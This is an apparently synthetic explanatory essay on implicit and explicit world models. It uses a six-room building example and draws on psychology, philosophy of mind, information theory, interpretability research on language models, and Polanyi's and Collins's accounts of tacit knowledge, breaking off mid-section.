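# Implicit and explicit world models: acting on structure that cannot be put into symbols

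## Acting on a model without being able to state it

A world model is an internal stand-in for part of an environment that a person, animal or machine uses when choosing what to do. Psychologists have worked with the idea since the 1940s. AI researchers adopted it from them and now argue about which of their systems have world models, and of what kind.

A system with an explicit world model can consult the model, put it to new uses and state it to another mind, which can then use it too. An implicit world model also shapes a system's behaviour, and someone who studies the system closely enough can recover the model, but the system does not hold it in a form it can state. Researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary of "explicit".

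### A building with six rooms

A building has an entrance hall with two doors. The left door leads to rooms 1, 3 and 5, in that order, and the right door leads to rooms 2, 4 and 6. Every door is one-way, so anyone who picks the wrong door in the hall can't go back. Two agents (an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal) are each given the number of a room they have to reach.

One of them, the list agent, stores a list of the doors: hall to 1 on the left, hall to 2 on the right, 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 2 to 4, 4 to 6. To reach room 5, it works backwards. Room 5 comes after 3, room 3 comes after 1, and room 1 is behind the left door, so the agent goes left.

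The trained agent has a set of numbers instead of a list. Many practice runs have adjusted these numbers until they return a good move for any current room and any destination. When sent to room 5, the agent also goes left, and it acts quickly because it doesn't work out the route first.

Both agents arrive. When a newcomer asks for the layout, the list agent writes out its six doors. The trained agent has no such list. It could print its numbers, but the newcomer wouldn't know what to do with them.

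An outsider can test the trained agent to learn the part of the layout that its choices depend on. If the outsider places it in the hall and names each room in turn as the goal, it goes left for 1, 3 and 5 and right for 2, 4 and 6. These six tests show which side each room is on, but not the order of the rooms. More tests of the same kind would not help, because there is only one way to go past the hall. In room 1, the right move is "forward" whether the goal is room 3 or room 5, so the agent can make every move correctly even if its numbers don't reflect which of the two is nearer.

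### What "world model" can mean

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition covers two narrower senses, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

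A *state representation* is a model of the current situation. Suppose the six rooms look alike and their doors have no numbers. An agent then has to keep track of the doors it has gone through. If it took the left door and then one more, it must be in room 3. Its memory that it is in room 3 is a state representation, which tells it where it is but not what will happen next.

A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and an action a, usually written P(s′ | s, a). In the building, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the left door jammed on one try in ten, P(room 1 | hall, left) would be 0.9 and P(hall | hall, left) would be 0.1. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use "world model" only in this sense. They define it as any approximation of the true transition probabilities whose error stays within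 a stated bound, and distinguish it from earlier uses of the term for representations of the environment's state alone.

Other papers use "world model" for both understanding the present and predicting the future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates a model for understanding, which compresses sensory input into a stable picture of the present situation, from a model for predicting, and points out that a system can infer a compact state good enough for decisions and still render the scene badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) treats the two as successive stages, in which an agent encodes what is there and then extrapolates to what may follow. Errors can enter at the encoding stage. If an agent encodes two different colours identically, it has lost the difference before it predicts anything, however well it understands how the world changes.

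A researcher who shows that a system keeps track of which room it is in has shown that it has a state representation. They need separate evidence to show whether it could work out what lies behind an untried door.

### Policies, planning and the "model-free" label

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Zhu defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has seen and done, together with its task, to a probability for each possible action. In the building, the only part of that history that matters is the current room. The trained agent's numbers are only a policy. The list agent also has a policy, since it always settles on a definite action, but it works out each choice when it needs one by *planning*, which means using a transition model to predict the consequences of actions before taking any.

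In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, the two designs are called *model-based* and *model-free*. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) describes model-based algorithms as computing the value of candidate actions from scratch, and model-free algorithms as storing values computed in advance, which makes choice more efficient but less flexible. In the building, the difference in flexibility appears when the builders rearrange two doors, so that room 3 now leads to 6 and room 4 leads to 5. The list agent changes two lines and goes right the next time it has to reach room 5. The trained agent keeps walking left until further practice has changed its numbers.

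A "model-free" agent is designed without a separate transition model to consult when it chooses. Its stored numbers can still contain structure from the environment, and we know that the trained agent's do, because the outsider recovered the two sides of the building from them. Zhu remarks that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world, and Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit models.

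One objection is that the trained agent could have memorised an answer for each combination of the building's seven places to stand (six rooms and the hall) and six possible goals, and a table of 42 answers may not be a model of anything. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, the scale starts with a look-up table of memorised answers. Next comes a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and then an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, which also shows where the planets will be relative to one another. At the top is a simulator that includes gravity and can answer questions such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell doubts that the look-up table should be called a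 model. She also stresses that all of these are tools for a user, so it matters how much work the user must do to get an answer.

The complaint is a good one for a building this small. The trained agent's 42 answers contain the layout only in the sense that an outsider can work it out from them, and the outsider has to supply most of the reasoning. The complaint weakens as the environment grows. A building with a thousand rooms has about a million combinations of place and goal. An agent that handles nearly all of them with a few thousand stored numbers has no space for a separate answer to each, and if it also does well on combinations it never practised, memorising cannot explain its success. It must be relying on some regularity of the building, such as odd-numbered rooms lying to the left.

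### What the trained numbers are

In practice the trained agent would be a *neural network*, a program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its stored numbers are called *weights*. The input is a row of numbers that encodes the present room and the goal. The first *layer* multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible move. The agent makes the move with the highest score.

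*Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with a better one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input, so goal 5 and goal 6 produce different activations from the same weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, work on the same principle with billions of weights, and they output a score for each possible next piece of text.

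If the network has learned that odd rooms are on the left, it may represent this as a combination of activations in a middle layer that is high for goals 1, 3 and 5 and low for the others. It can act on this combination even though the fact isn't stated in words anywhere in the network.

### Craik's small-scale model and Tolman's rats

Accounts of the idea usually start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. (The website *What are mental models?* gives priority to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as mental experiments on a diagram.) In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) asked how someone can design a bridge and know that it will carry a train without building several to see which collapse. He answered that the nervous system carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out the alternatives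 on that model. The thinker translates an external process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, or at least recognises the events when they come.

A model in Craik's sense has a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it models, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like that thing. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that does not resemble the sea. The machine adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum closely follows the height of the tide.

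Craik used "symbol" broadly, to include words, numbers, the positions of gears and patterns of excitation in nerves. A model in his sense could therefore be entirely implicit, as the tide predictor's is. He said that he would study the scope of such models "without enquiring into the relation between such neural patterns" and the words and numbers of ordinary thought, but the list agent and the trained agent differ in exactly that relation.

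Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea by studying rats. Most learning theorists of his day thought that a rat in a maze learns links between stimuli and responses. Their favourite comparison, according to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought this account was much too simple. In one experiment, he and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze without food for ten days, then put food at the end. Almost at once, these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout before they found any food, which is hard to explain if rats learn only which turns lead to food.

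A second experiment, from 1946, became the standard textbook example. Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked that route and offered eighteen new paths that fanned out in different directions. Just over a third of the rats took a path that ended close to where the food had been, more than took any other path. In his 1948 paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", Tolman concluded that a rat builds something like a map.

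The sunburst result is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because a lamp had stood near the food and a rat could have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* says that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, which are far from simple, and that some researchers in the 1990s wanted to abandon the concept of a cognitive map or the assumption that mammals form one. The 1948 paper's place in history is also disputed. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that Tolman was continuing a dispute among behaviourists, and that later readers made him into a founder of cognitive psychology. The finding about unrewarded rats is stronger evidence that animals learn structure before they have a use for it.

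Early AI programs took Craik's idea literally, using models that programmers wrote by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts how these models failed to scale beyond toy settings, and how by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they might learn a model in training that no programmer had written. Most current discussion of *implicit* world models comes from that possibility.

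### Three questions inside one word

Calling a world model implicit conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the system contains the structure, whether the system uses it, and whether anyone can transfer it.

Reaching the right room is poor evidence that an agent contains the layout. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that Harvard and MIT researchers trained on directions in Manhattan. The model gave nearly perfect routes between any two points, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. On Quanta's reading, it had a large patchwork of local rules of thumb that did not fit together, rather than a coherent street map. To establish that the structure is present, someone has to recover it from the system, as the outsider did with six questions, and check that the pieces are consistent with each other.

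If we put a copy of the door list in the trained agent's pocket, the agent carries the complete layout, including the order of the rooms, but its route doesn't change. We can test whether an agent uses its list by altering the list. Swapping "left" and "right" sends the list agent through the wrong door but doesn't affect where the trained agent goes. Networks can similarly carry information they don't use, so reading a fact out of the activations doesn't show whether the fact affects behaviour.

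The list agent's six lines are an example of *transfer by symbols*, which means passing on a message that the recipient can use through concepts it already has, without being retrained or rebuilt. Success depends partly on the recipient, since the newcomer must already know what a room and a door are. The trained agent could pass a test of this kind of transfer by handing over the list in its pocket, even though it never acts on what the list contains. It would fail without the list, but its choices on every visit to the hall would still depend on the layout.

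The newcomer can also benefit in other ways. If it is a network with the same architecture, an engineer can copy the trained agent's weights into it, and it will find its way at once without receiving a message it could read. The outsider can also write "odd rooms left, even rooms right" on a card, which transfers the layout through symbols to any newcomer who can read. But the outsider put the layout into words, and the trained agent still cannot state it.

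## What makes a representation explicit

The list agent's six lines look explicit and the trained agent's numbers don't, but it is hard to say why. One answer is that the list has a separate line for each door. Another is that the list agent can look up a door with very little work. Philosophers and psychologists have based competing definitions on these two answers and several others, and sometimes the same agent's representation is explicit under one definition and implicit under another.

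### A token for each fact

On one classical definition, a system represents a fact explicitly if it contains a distinct physical item, called a *token*, that stands for the fact. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) attributes this view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that the mind, like a classical computer, works by manipulating symbols according to their form. Fodor thought an idea can cause behaviour only if the thinker has a token of it at the time.

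The list fits this definition well. The line "3 to 5" stands for one door, and someone can delete it without disturbing the other five lines. The agent's method of working backwards doesn't need its own line. If the agent had to read its method from a list before every step, it would need another method for reading that list, and so on without end. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that some rules have to be built into the machinery.

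Networks are harder to classify because each weight in the trained agent can contribute to many answers, so there may be no group of weights that represents one side of the building and nothing else. Brains seem to work similarly, and Steiner points out that neuroscientists have dismissed the idea that a single cell, or a fixed group of cells, represents only one thing. If a representation needs a physically separate token to be explicit, networks and brains may have no explicit representations.

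Steiner responds with a weaker definition, on which a system represents something explicitly at a given moment if a distinguishable pattern occurs in it whose function is to carry that content. The pattern can share units with other patterns, as long as it doesn't coincide completely with one of them. If the trained agent has a combination of activations that is high for goals 1, 3 and 5, that combination could qualify while the agent is choosing a door. The weights couldn't qualify, because the same weights store many things at once.

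Having a token doesn't cover everything people mean by "explicit", though. If the builders print the door list in a cipher that the list agent can't break, each door still has its own line, but the agent can't use the list.

### The cost of access

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, shifted attention from where information is located to how quickly a system can retrieve and use it. The numeral "42" and the phrase "the square root of 1,764" pick out the same number, but most readers have to calculate the square root before they can use it. On this approach, the numeral is more explicit than the phrase, and explicitness comes in degrees. It also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the squares up to fifty can get 42 from the phrase without calculating.

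According to Steiner, Kirsh also required tokens, in the form of symbols that are easy to separate from each other and that a reader can take in within constant time, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The philosopher Andy Clark dropped the demand for a separate token and proposed two scales, one for how easily a system can use a piece of information and one for how many different ways it can use it. The trained agent does very well on ease and badly on variety. It can immediately use the side of room 5 to choose a door, but it can't use it to draw a plan of the building.

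This approach works well for knowledge that is ready for use but hard to put into words. A woman who hears a dog bark behind a hedge can point towards it straight away, even if she would struggle to describe the direction. Psychologists who test for explicit knowledge by asking for a verbal report could miss what she knows.

Steiner has two main objections to defining explicitness by access. First, some parts of the mind, such as the early stages of vision, work on information that the rest of the mind can't reach. The definition implies that this information isn't explicit, even where it is plainly present and in use. Second, the definition ignores the difference between a fact someone is recalling now and one they could recall if asked. He concludes that Kirsh and Clark have described when a system explicitly *knows* something, not when it explicitly represents it. Monge Martínez (1998),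 in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, offers a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a continuous scale.

The next stage of visual processing is also a reader, and it gets the information with little computation. This weakens the objection about vision, which assumes that the reader is the whole person. Once we specify the reader, we can ask how much information it can extract.

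### Usable information

Xu and colleagues formalized this question in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let X be what the reader sees, Y what the reader wants to predict, and V the set of prediction methods the reader can carry out. Each method assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value, so the penalty is 0 bits if that probability was 100% and 1 bit if it was 50%.

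Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest it can achieve when it sees nothing. The usable information, which the paper calls *predictive V-information*, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Claude Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of the total information X contains about Y. With a smaller V, it gives only the information about Y that a reader limited to those methods can extract from X.

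Encryption makes the gap as wide as possible. Suppose a message tells a visitor which door leads to room 5 with one word, "left" or "right", each equally likely. The sender encrypts it with a public-key cipher, which uses a key anyone may see to encrypt messages and a private key to decrypt them. The sender also adds random padding so that nobody can check a guess by encrypting it.

The visitor has the encrypted message and the public key. With unlimited time, they could try every private key until one fitted, so the message and public key together determine the answer, and the total information is 1 bit. But the visitor's V contains only methods that finish within a day on a laptop, and if the cipher is sound, none of these does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The penalty is 1 bit with or without the message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

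If the cipher had a flaw that let the visitor get the word right nine times in ten, the average penalty would fall to about 0.47 bits, and the usable information would be about 0.53.

A friend who has the private key then decrypts the message. The visitor reads the word, the penalty drops to 0, and the usable information becomes 1 bit. The total information hasn't changed. In Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot make it more informative about its subject. Usable information can rise, however, because the friend did a computation that was outside the visitor's V.

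A layer in a network can do the same for whatever reads its output. Suppose the goal arrives as a number from 1 to 6, and the reader can only check whether the number is above some threshold. Odd and even rooms alternate, so no threshold separates the two sides of the building, and the best one gives the reader about 0.19 bits of information on which side the goal is. If a layer first computes whether the number is odd, the same reader gets the full bit. The layer's output contains less information than the original number, because it no longer shows which room on that side is the goal.

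Whoever applies the formula chooses V. Researchers who train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations, choose V by choosing the kind of probe.

### The chess program and its queen

The designer of a chess program once criticised a rival program to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program was equivalent to the statement "I should get my queen out early".

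Dennett later distinguished three ways for a system to have information. Information is *explicit* if the right place in the system contains a structured object that has a meaning, and the system has a mechanism that reads it. It is *implicit* if it follows logically from what is explicit. It is *tacit* if it is part of how the system works without being explicit or following from anything explicit. The list in the trained agent's pocket isn't explicit on this definition, because no mechanism in the agent reads it. Dennett's "implicit" is also much narrower than the "implicit" in "implicit world model", which is closer to his "tacit".

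His account of the implicit has the awkward consequence that someone who has memorised the axioms of geometry has implicit information about every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved. Unlike logical implication, a definition based on how much work it takes to access information separates consequences that are easy to derive from those that are hopelessly hard.

The chess case leaves open where the information is. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) considers several possibilities, one of which is that the information can depend on the order in which a program does things. A fault-finding program might check the capacitors in a circuit only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if its memory holds no record of this. A chess program might similarly consider its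 pieces from least to most valuable and stop at the first good move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find early in the game, it will reject the moves of its lesser pieces and get to the queen too soon.

Some of the information can also lie outside the system. Cummins imagines directions to his house that list turns and use a parked car as a landmark. Nobody could work out where the house is from the directions alone, because the streets supply the rest of the information. If someone moves the car, the same directions might lead to the bus depot. Similarly, if the chess program had poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, good opponents could exploit them by drawing out its queen, and early queen moves would then be the opponents' goal.

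The trained agent's grasp of the building depends partly on the corridor, which puts the rooms in order for it. An observer who says the agent knows this order is mistakenly attributing a property of the building to the agent.

In another version of the story, the programmer writes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that even this program does not believe it should move its queen early. It carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He argues that a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it can be used as a premise in reasoning and revised in light of evidence.

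He compares an expert and a novice at repairing appliances. The expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that the plug is worth checking. The novice is slower, but could use the same belief to make a dangerous appliance safe by unplugging it. A system with only the expert's rule couldn't do this, because the rule applies only to appliances that don't start.

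### Davies's middle position

Cummins's test is strict. People follow the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules or use them as premises, and the linguist Noam Chomsky credited speakers with tacit knowledge of these rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked why we should say that a speaker follows one set rather than another if nobody has written any of them down.

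In 1990, the British philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge as more than conforming to a rule but less than storing it. His definition concerns the causes inside a system, whereas the better-known idea of the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins concerns what people can't put into words. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's account with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it meets three constraints.

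- *Semantic description.* Its inputs and outputs have to mean something. Sentences and city names do.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several of its answers follow a common pattern of meaning, a single component has to be involved in producing all of them. "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and "The Eiffel Tower is located in" should both lead to "Paris" by way of the same component.
- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs with the same meaning have to share some physical property that sends them to that component.

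Causal systematicity is the most important criterion, and it answers Quine, because an experimenter can test it by interfering with the network. If the network has one component for the Eiffel Tower, changing that component should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower. But if it has memorised each sentence separately, changing what produces one answer should not affect the others.

The same test separates two versions of the trained agent that behave identically. In one version, 42 separate mechanisms produce the 42 answers. In the other, a single component responds to odd-numbered goals. If an experimenter reverses this component while the agent stands in the hall, the agent goes the wrong way for rooms 1, 3 and 5. Only this second version has tacit knowledge that the odd rooms are on the left.

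Davies doubted that networks could meet the third constraint. They represent an input as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for a word changes with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing guarantees that they will reach the same component.

Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical for the argument to work. Language models turn words into long rows of numbers, called *embeddings*, and similar meanings get similar numbers. She proposes a weaker constraint, that inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together and so receive similar processing. For single words, the models may even meet the stricter requirement of identical patterns. The first layer usually looks up each word or word fragment in a fixed table, so "coffee"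 starts with the same numbers in both phrases, and only later layers mix in the context. But closeness doesn't prove that two inputs share a mechanism, and Budding relies on experiments to show that.

Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where a language model stores facts. They corrupted the model's activations so that it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treated such a module as a store in which the subject of a sentence works as a key that retrieves facts about it. They then changed the module's weights so that "Eiffel Tower" retrieved "Rome". The model gave the new answer to paraphrases as well as to the original sentence, and most unrelated facts stayed intact, roughly as one would expect if a single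 component served all the sentences about the tower's location.

Budding discusses two weaknesses in the evidence. First, some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or changed unrelated answers. Second, when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing method had identified. Writing a new fact into a module therefore doesn't show that the old fact was there, since the old fact could be spread over several layers.

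The method also uses the tower's name as its key. This makes it a weaker test than Davies's constraint calls for, because two sentences can depend on the same fact without sharing a word. The experiments make it plausible that paraphrases share some of their processing, but they don't show which component is shared or whether there is only one.

The constraint may be too demanding. A network that handles new cases well through many overlapping mechanisms would fail it and be classed with look-up tables.

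### Degrees of explicitness

The psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, start from ordinary speech. If someone mentions that Ben is a bachelor, they tell us explicitly that he is a bachelor and implicitly that he is unmarried. Dienes and Perner count a fact as explicit in the mind if some internal state has the function of indicating exactly that fact and the system can enter a different state when the fact doesn't hold. Whatever else has to be true for the person to know the fact can stay implicit.

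A single piece of knowledge can therefore be explicit in some respects and implicit in others. When a woman sees that the animal in front of her is a cat, her mind might explicitly represent only the property of being a cat. It might also represent the particular animal as having that property. It might further represent that this is true now, and in reality rather than in a story. At the most explicit level, it also represents that she knows it. Dienes and Perner argue that this order is roughly fixed, so that anyone who represents a later element explicitly also represents the earlier ones.

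They illustrate the bottom of the scale with a game in which a player calls out "cat" or "dog" as animals appear. The player's words distinguish cats from dogs, but the game has no words for "this one" or "now". Similarly, the trained agent outputs "left" when given goal 5, and everything else about the situation remains implicit, including that the answer concerns this building today.

Their theory explains an odd result in experiments on subliminal perception. An experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice it. When later asked to name milk products, they mention butter more often than they otherwise would, yet they can't say which word has just appeared. Dienes and Perner suggest that these people represent butter but not an event in which the word appeared. If the experimenter tells them to guess, they do better, because guessing allows them to say whatever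 comes to mind.

The higher levels show a limit of the list agent, which treats every line on its list as true. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep "this is a telephone" apart from what she believes. The list agent cannot do this. To work out what would happen if the builders swapped two doors, it would need a way to mark a line as a supposition.

Steiner finds the underlying definition too loose because it doesn't specify whether an "internal state" can be spread across units that also belong to other states. On a broad reading, a network's weights count as explicit, and it is then unclear what would count as implicit.

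### Simulators that engineers call explicit

Engineers use "explicit" and "implicit" in another sense. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) defines an explicit world model as a learned transition model that the agent can run forward on its own. One part compresses the agent's observations into an internal state. The policy proposes an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats. The imagined sequence of states is called a *rollout*. An implicit world model has learned regularities that help with prediction, but it has no separate function that can be run forward like this.

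An agent can keep the same simulator when its task changes. Planning with the simulator also reduces the need for trial and error, which matters when a mistake would damage a robot.

But the simulator can be a neural network with millions of weights that nobody can interpret. The agent can consult it and put it to new uses, so it meets two of the three conditions for an explicit world model in the six-room example. It meets the third only if the agent can also state what the simulator contains. Conversely, a language model might describe all six doors correctly, in terms any newcomer could follow, and have no separate simulator.

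### Is it explicit that room 5 is on the left?

The definitions classify even this one fact differently. No line of the list says that room 5 is on the left, so the list agent has to derive it from three lines, and in a building with a thousand rooms it might need hundreds. The trained agent computes "left" in a single pass through its layers. Judged only by speed of access, the trained agent's information about the side is more explicit than the list agent's.

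| Definition | List agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate token for the fact (Fodor) | Not explicit, since no line stands for it | Not explicit if the weights are shared |
| Speed of access (Kirsh) | Less explicit, since the agent has to derive it | More explicit, but only for choosing a door |
| Dennett's three kinds | Implicit, since it follows from three lines | Tacit |
| Davies's tacit knowledge | Present, since the line "hall to 1 on the left" serves every trip to rooms 1, 3 and 5 | Present only if one component serves all three goals |
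| A separate simulator (Oh) | Explicit | Implicit |

These verdicts conflict only if we expect one definition to answer every question about the agents. Usable information, with clear limits on the reader, is the best tool for finding out whether the structure is *present*. The limits matter because the goal number determines which side a room is on, so a powerful enough reader could learn the rule about odd numbers and "find" the side in the bare input before the agent had learned anything.

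Whether the agent *uses* the structure is a causal question. Davies's causal systematicity is the definition that addresses this question, because an experimenter can test for such systematicity by changing a component and seeing where the agent goes.

For *transfer*, Kirsh is right to measure explicitness by how hard the information is to access, but the measure should be how hard it is for the recipient. A list in a private code is explicit to an agent that can read the code, but it doesn't help a newcomer who can't.

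## Why some human knowledge does not pass on in words

A private code is only one reason a message can fail to pass on what its sender knows. Someone who rides a bicycle well may have nothing useful to say about how to do it, and a physicist's correct description of cycling won't keep a beginner upright. Psychologists can study such failures quite directly by asking people what they know and comparing their answers with what they do.

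### Knowing how and telling how

In 1945, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing how* to do something from *knowing that* something is true. He argued against the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. People can consider a rule well or badly, so on this view they would first need to consider another rule for doing that well, and so on without end. An agent that acts by looking things up in a list would face the same regress if it had to look up how to use the list.

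Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that does not determine which knowledge people can put into words. A recipe passes on know-how in words. You can also know that the woman across the street is your aunt but be unable to tell a stranger how to pick her out of a crowd.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used faces to introduce his claim that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a familiar face among a million others, but usually can't say how. *Tacit knowledge*, in the sense that comes from Polanyi, is knowledge that guides action but that its holder can't put into words, or that no one has yet put into words. Davies uses the term in a different, technical sense, which concerns the causes of a system's answers.

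Polanyi's slogan doesn't specify in what sense we "can't" put some knowledge into words. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether we can put parts of such knowledge into words but not all of it at once, or whether some elements can never go into words. Polanyi partly clarifies this with the police Identikit, which a witness uses to build a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that the witness can communicate the face this way only because they can match each drawing against a memory. The witness can therefore share one piece of knowledge, what the face looks like, without being able to share another, how the matching works.

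### Lasers, strings and bicycles

The British sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by watching scientists fail to copy each other's equipment. In the 1970s, he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design that already worked in the United States. No one got a laser working from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had also learned something essential through personal contact. Even a scientist who had already built a working laser had trouble building a second.

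One hidden requirement was that a wire at the top of the laser had to be short, because a longer wire has more inductance and so opposes rapid changes in current more strongly. Early builders who copied an existing laser made the wire short without knowing that its length mattered.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) turned these observations into a general account. He began by defining explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can transfer, at least to some extent, through *strings*. A string is any physical thing with a pattern, such as a page of writing, a sound wave or the marks that waves leave on a beach. Collins wanted a word with almost no content. He argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a word like "symbol" already contains the idea of meaning, so using it to explain how knowledge becomes explicit risks arguing in a circle.

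He then divided tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps it tacit. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the holder may be keeping it secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders failed to write down was of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, stays tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there.

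The physician Stephen Henry applied these categories to his own work in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*. He describes a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed. The knowledge he lacks is relational, because she could tell him. The limit would be somatic if her rash depended on antibody levels, which she can't feel. She couldn't say when it changes, although a machine could measure the levels. Another patient liked her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. She could say so, but her judgement relied on a shared sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, and Henry thinks nobody could turn that sense into a general formula.

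Most skills mix the three kinds. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

r ∝ v² / α

A cyclist who is moving at 18 kilometres an hour and tips by 5 degrees must steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres to stay upright. At twice the speed, the radius is about 117 metres. No human can work this out in time to avoid falling, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might. Riding through traffic also requires collective knowledge, such as a sense of when drivers will give way.

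Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He means that small advances on present science won't make collective knowledge explicit, though he allows that someone may yet find a scientific explanation of social life that would.

### Thornton's objection to strings

Thornton thinks that strings are the wrong test of whether knowledge is explicit. Collins once wrote that the possibility of a bicycle-riding robot makes this aspect of cycling "not quite so tacit after all", but building such a robot doesn't change what any cyclist knows or how they know it. Thornton makes the same point about typing. A skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, a beginner looks for each key, and a typing machine knows nothing. Collins treats these differences as facts about humans rather than about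 knowledge. Thornton concludes that Collins set out to classify ways of knowing how to do tasks but classified the tasks instead.

Thornton also thinks that Collins's definition of the explicit covers too much. Almost every physical object is a string, and Collins says that transforming one string into another is ultimately ordinary cause and effect. If anything we can explain by cause and effect is explicit, very little remains tacit. Thornton would instead contrast the tacit with what people can express in words or other signs, given a community that uses them.

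He even doubts that the laser builders had tacit knowledge of the short wire, because nobody knew that it had to be short. They got the length right by copying a working design.

Collins's approach suits the question of whether anyone could ever write down how to do a task, since the answer shouldn't depend on what one cyclist can say. Thornton's test is better for judging whether knowledge can be passed on in symbols, because a file of the trained agent's weights counts as a string, but a newcomer couldn't read it.

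### Four obstacles

Collins's categories describe where tacit knowledge comes from. To interpret an experiment, we also need to know why the knowledge fails to pass from the person who has it to the person who wants it.

People sometimes can't put what they know into words because they have no access to it. A witness looking at a police sketch, for example, can't observe how their own brain matches the drawn nose to the one they remember. Another person may still discover this by studying the witness, so a person's inability to describe their own knowledge doesn't mean that nobody can describe it.

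The recipient may lack the necessary concepts. "Keep the top wire short to reduce the inductance" helps a physicist, but means little to someone who has never heard of inductance. Teaching can supply missing concepts, as when chess grandmasters learned new ones from a chess program.

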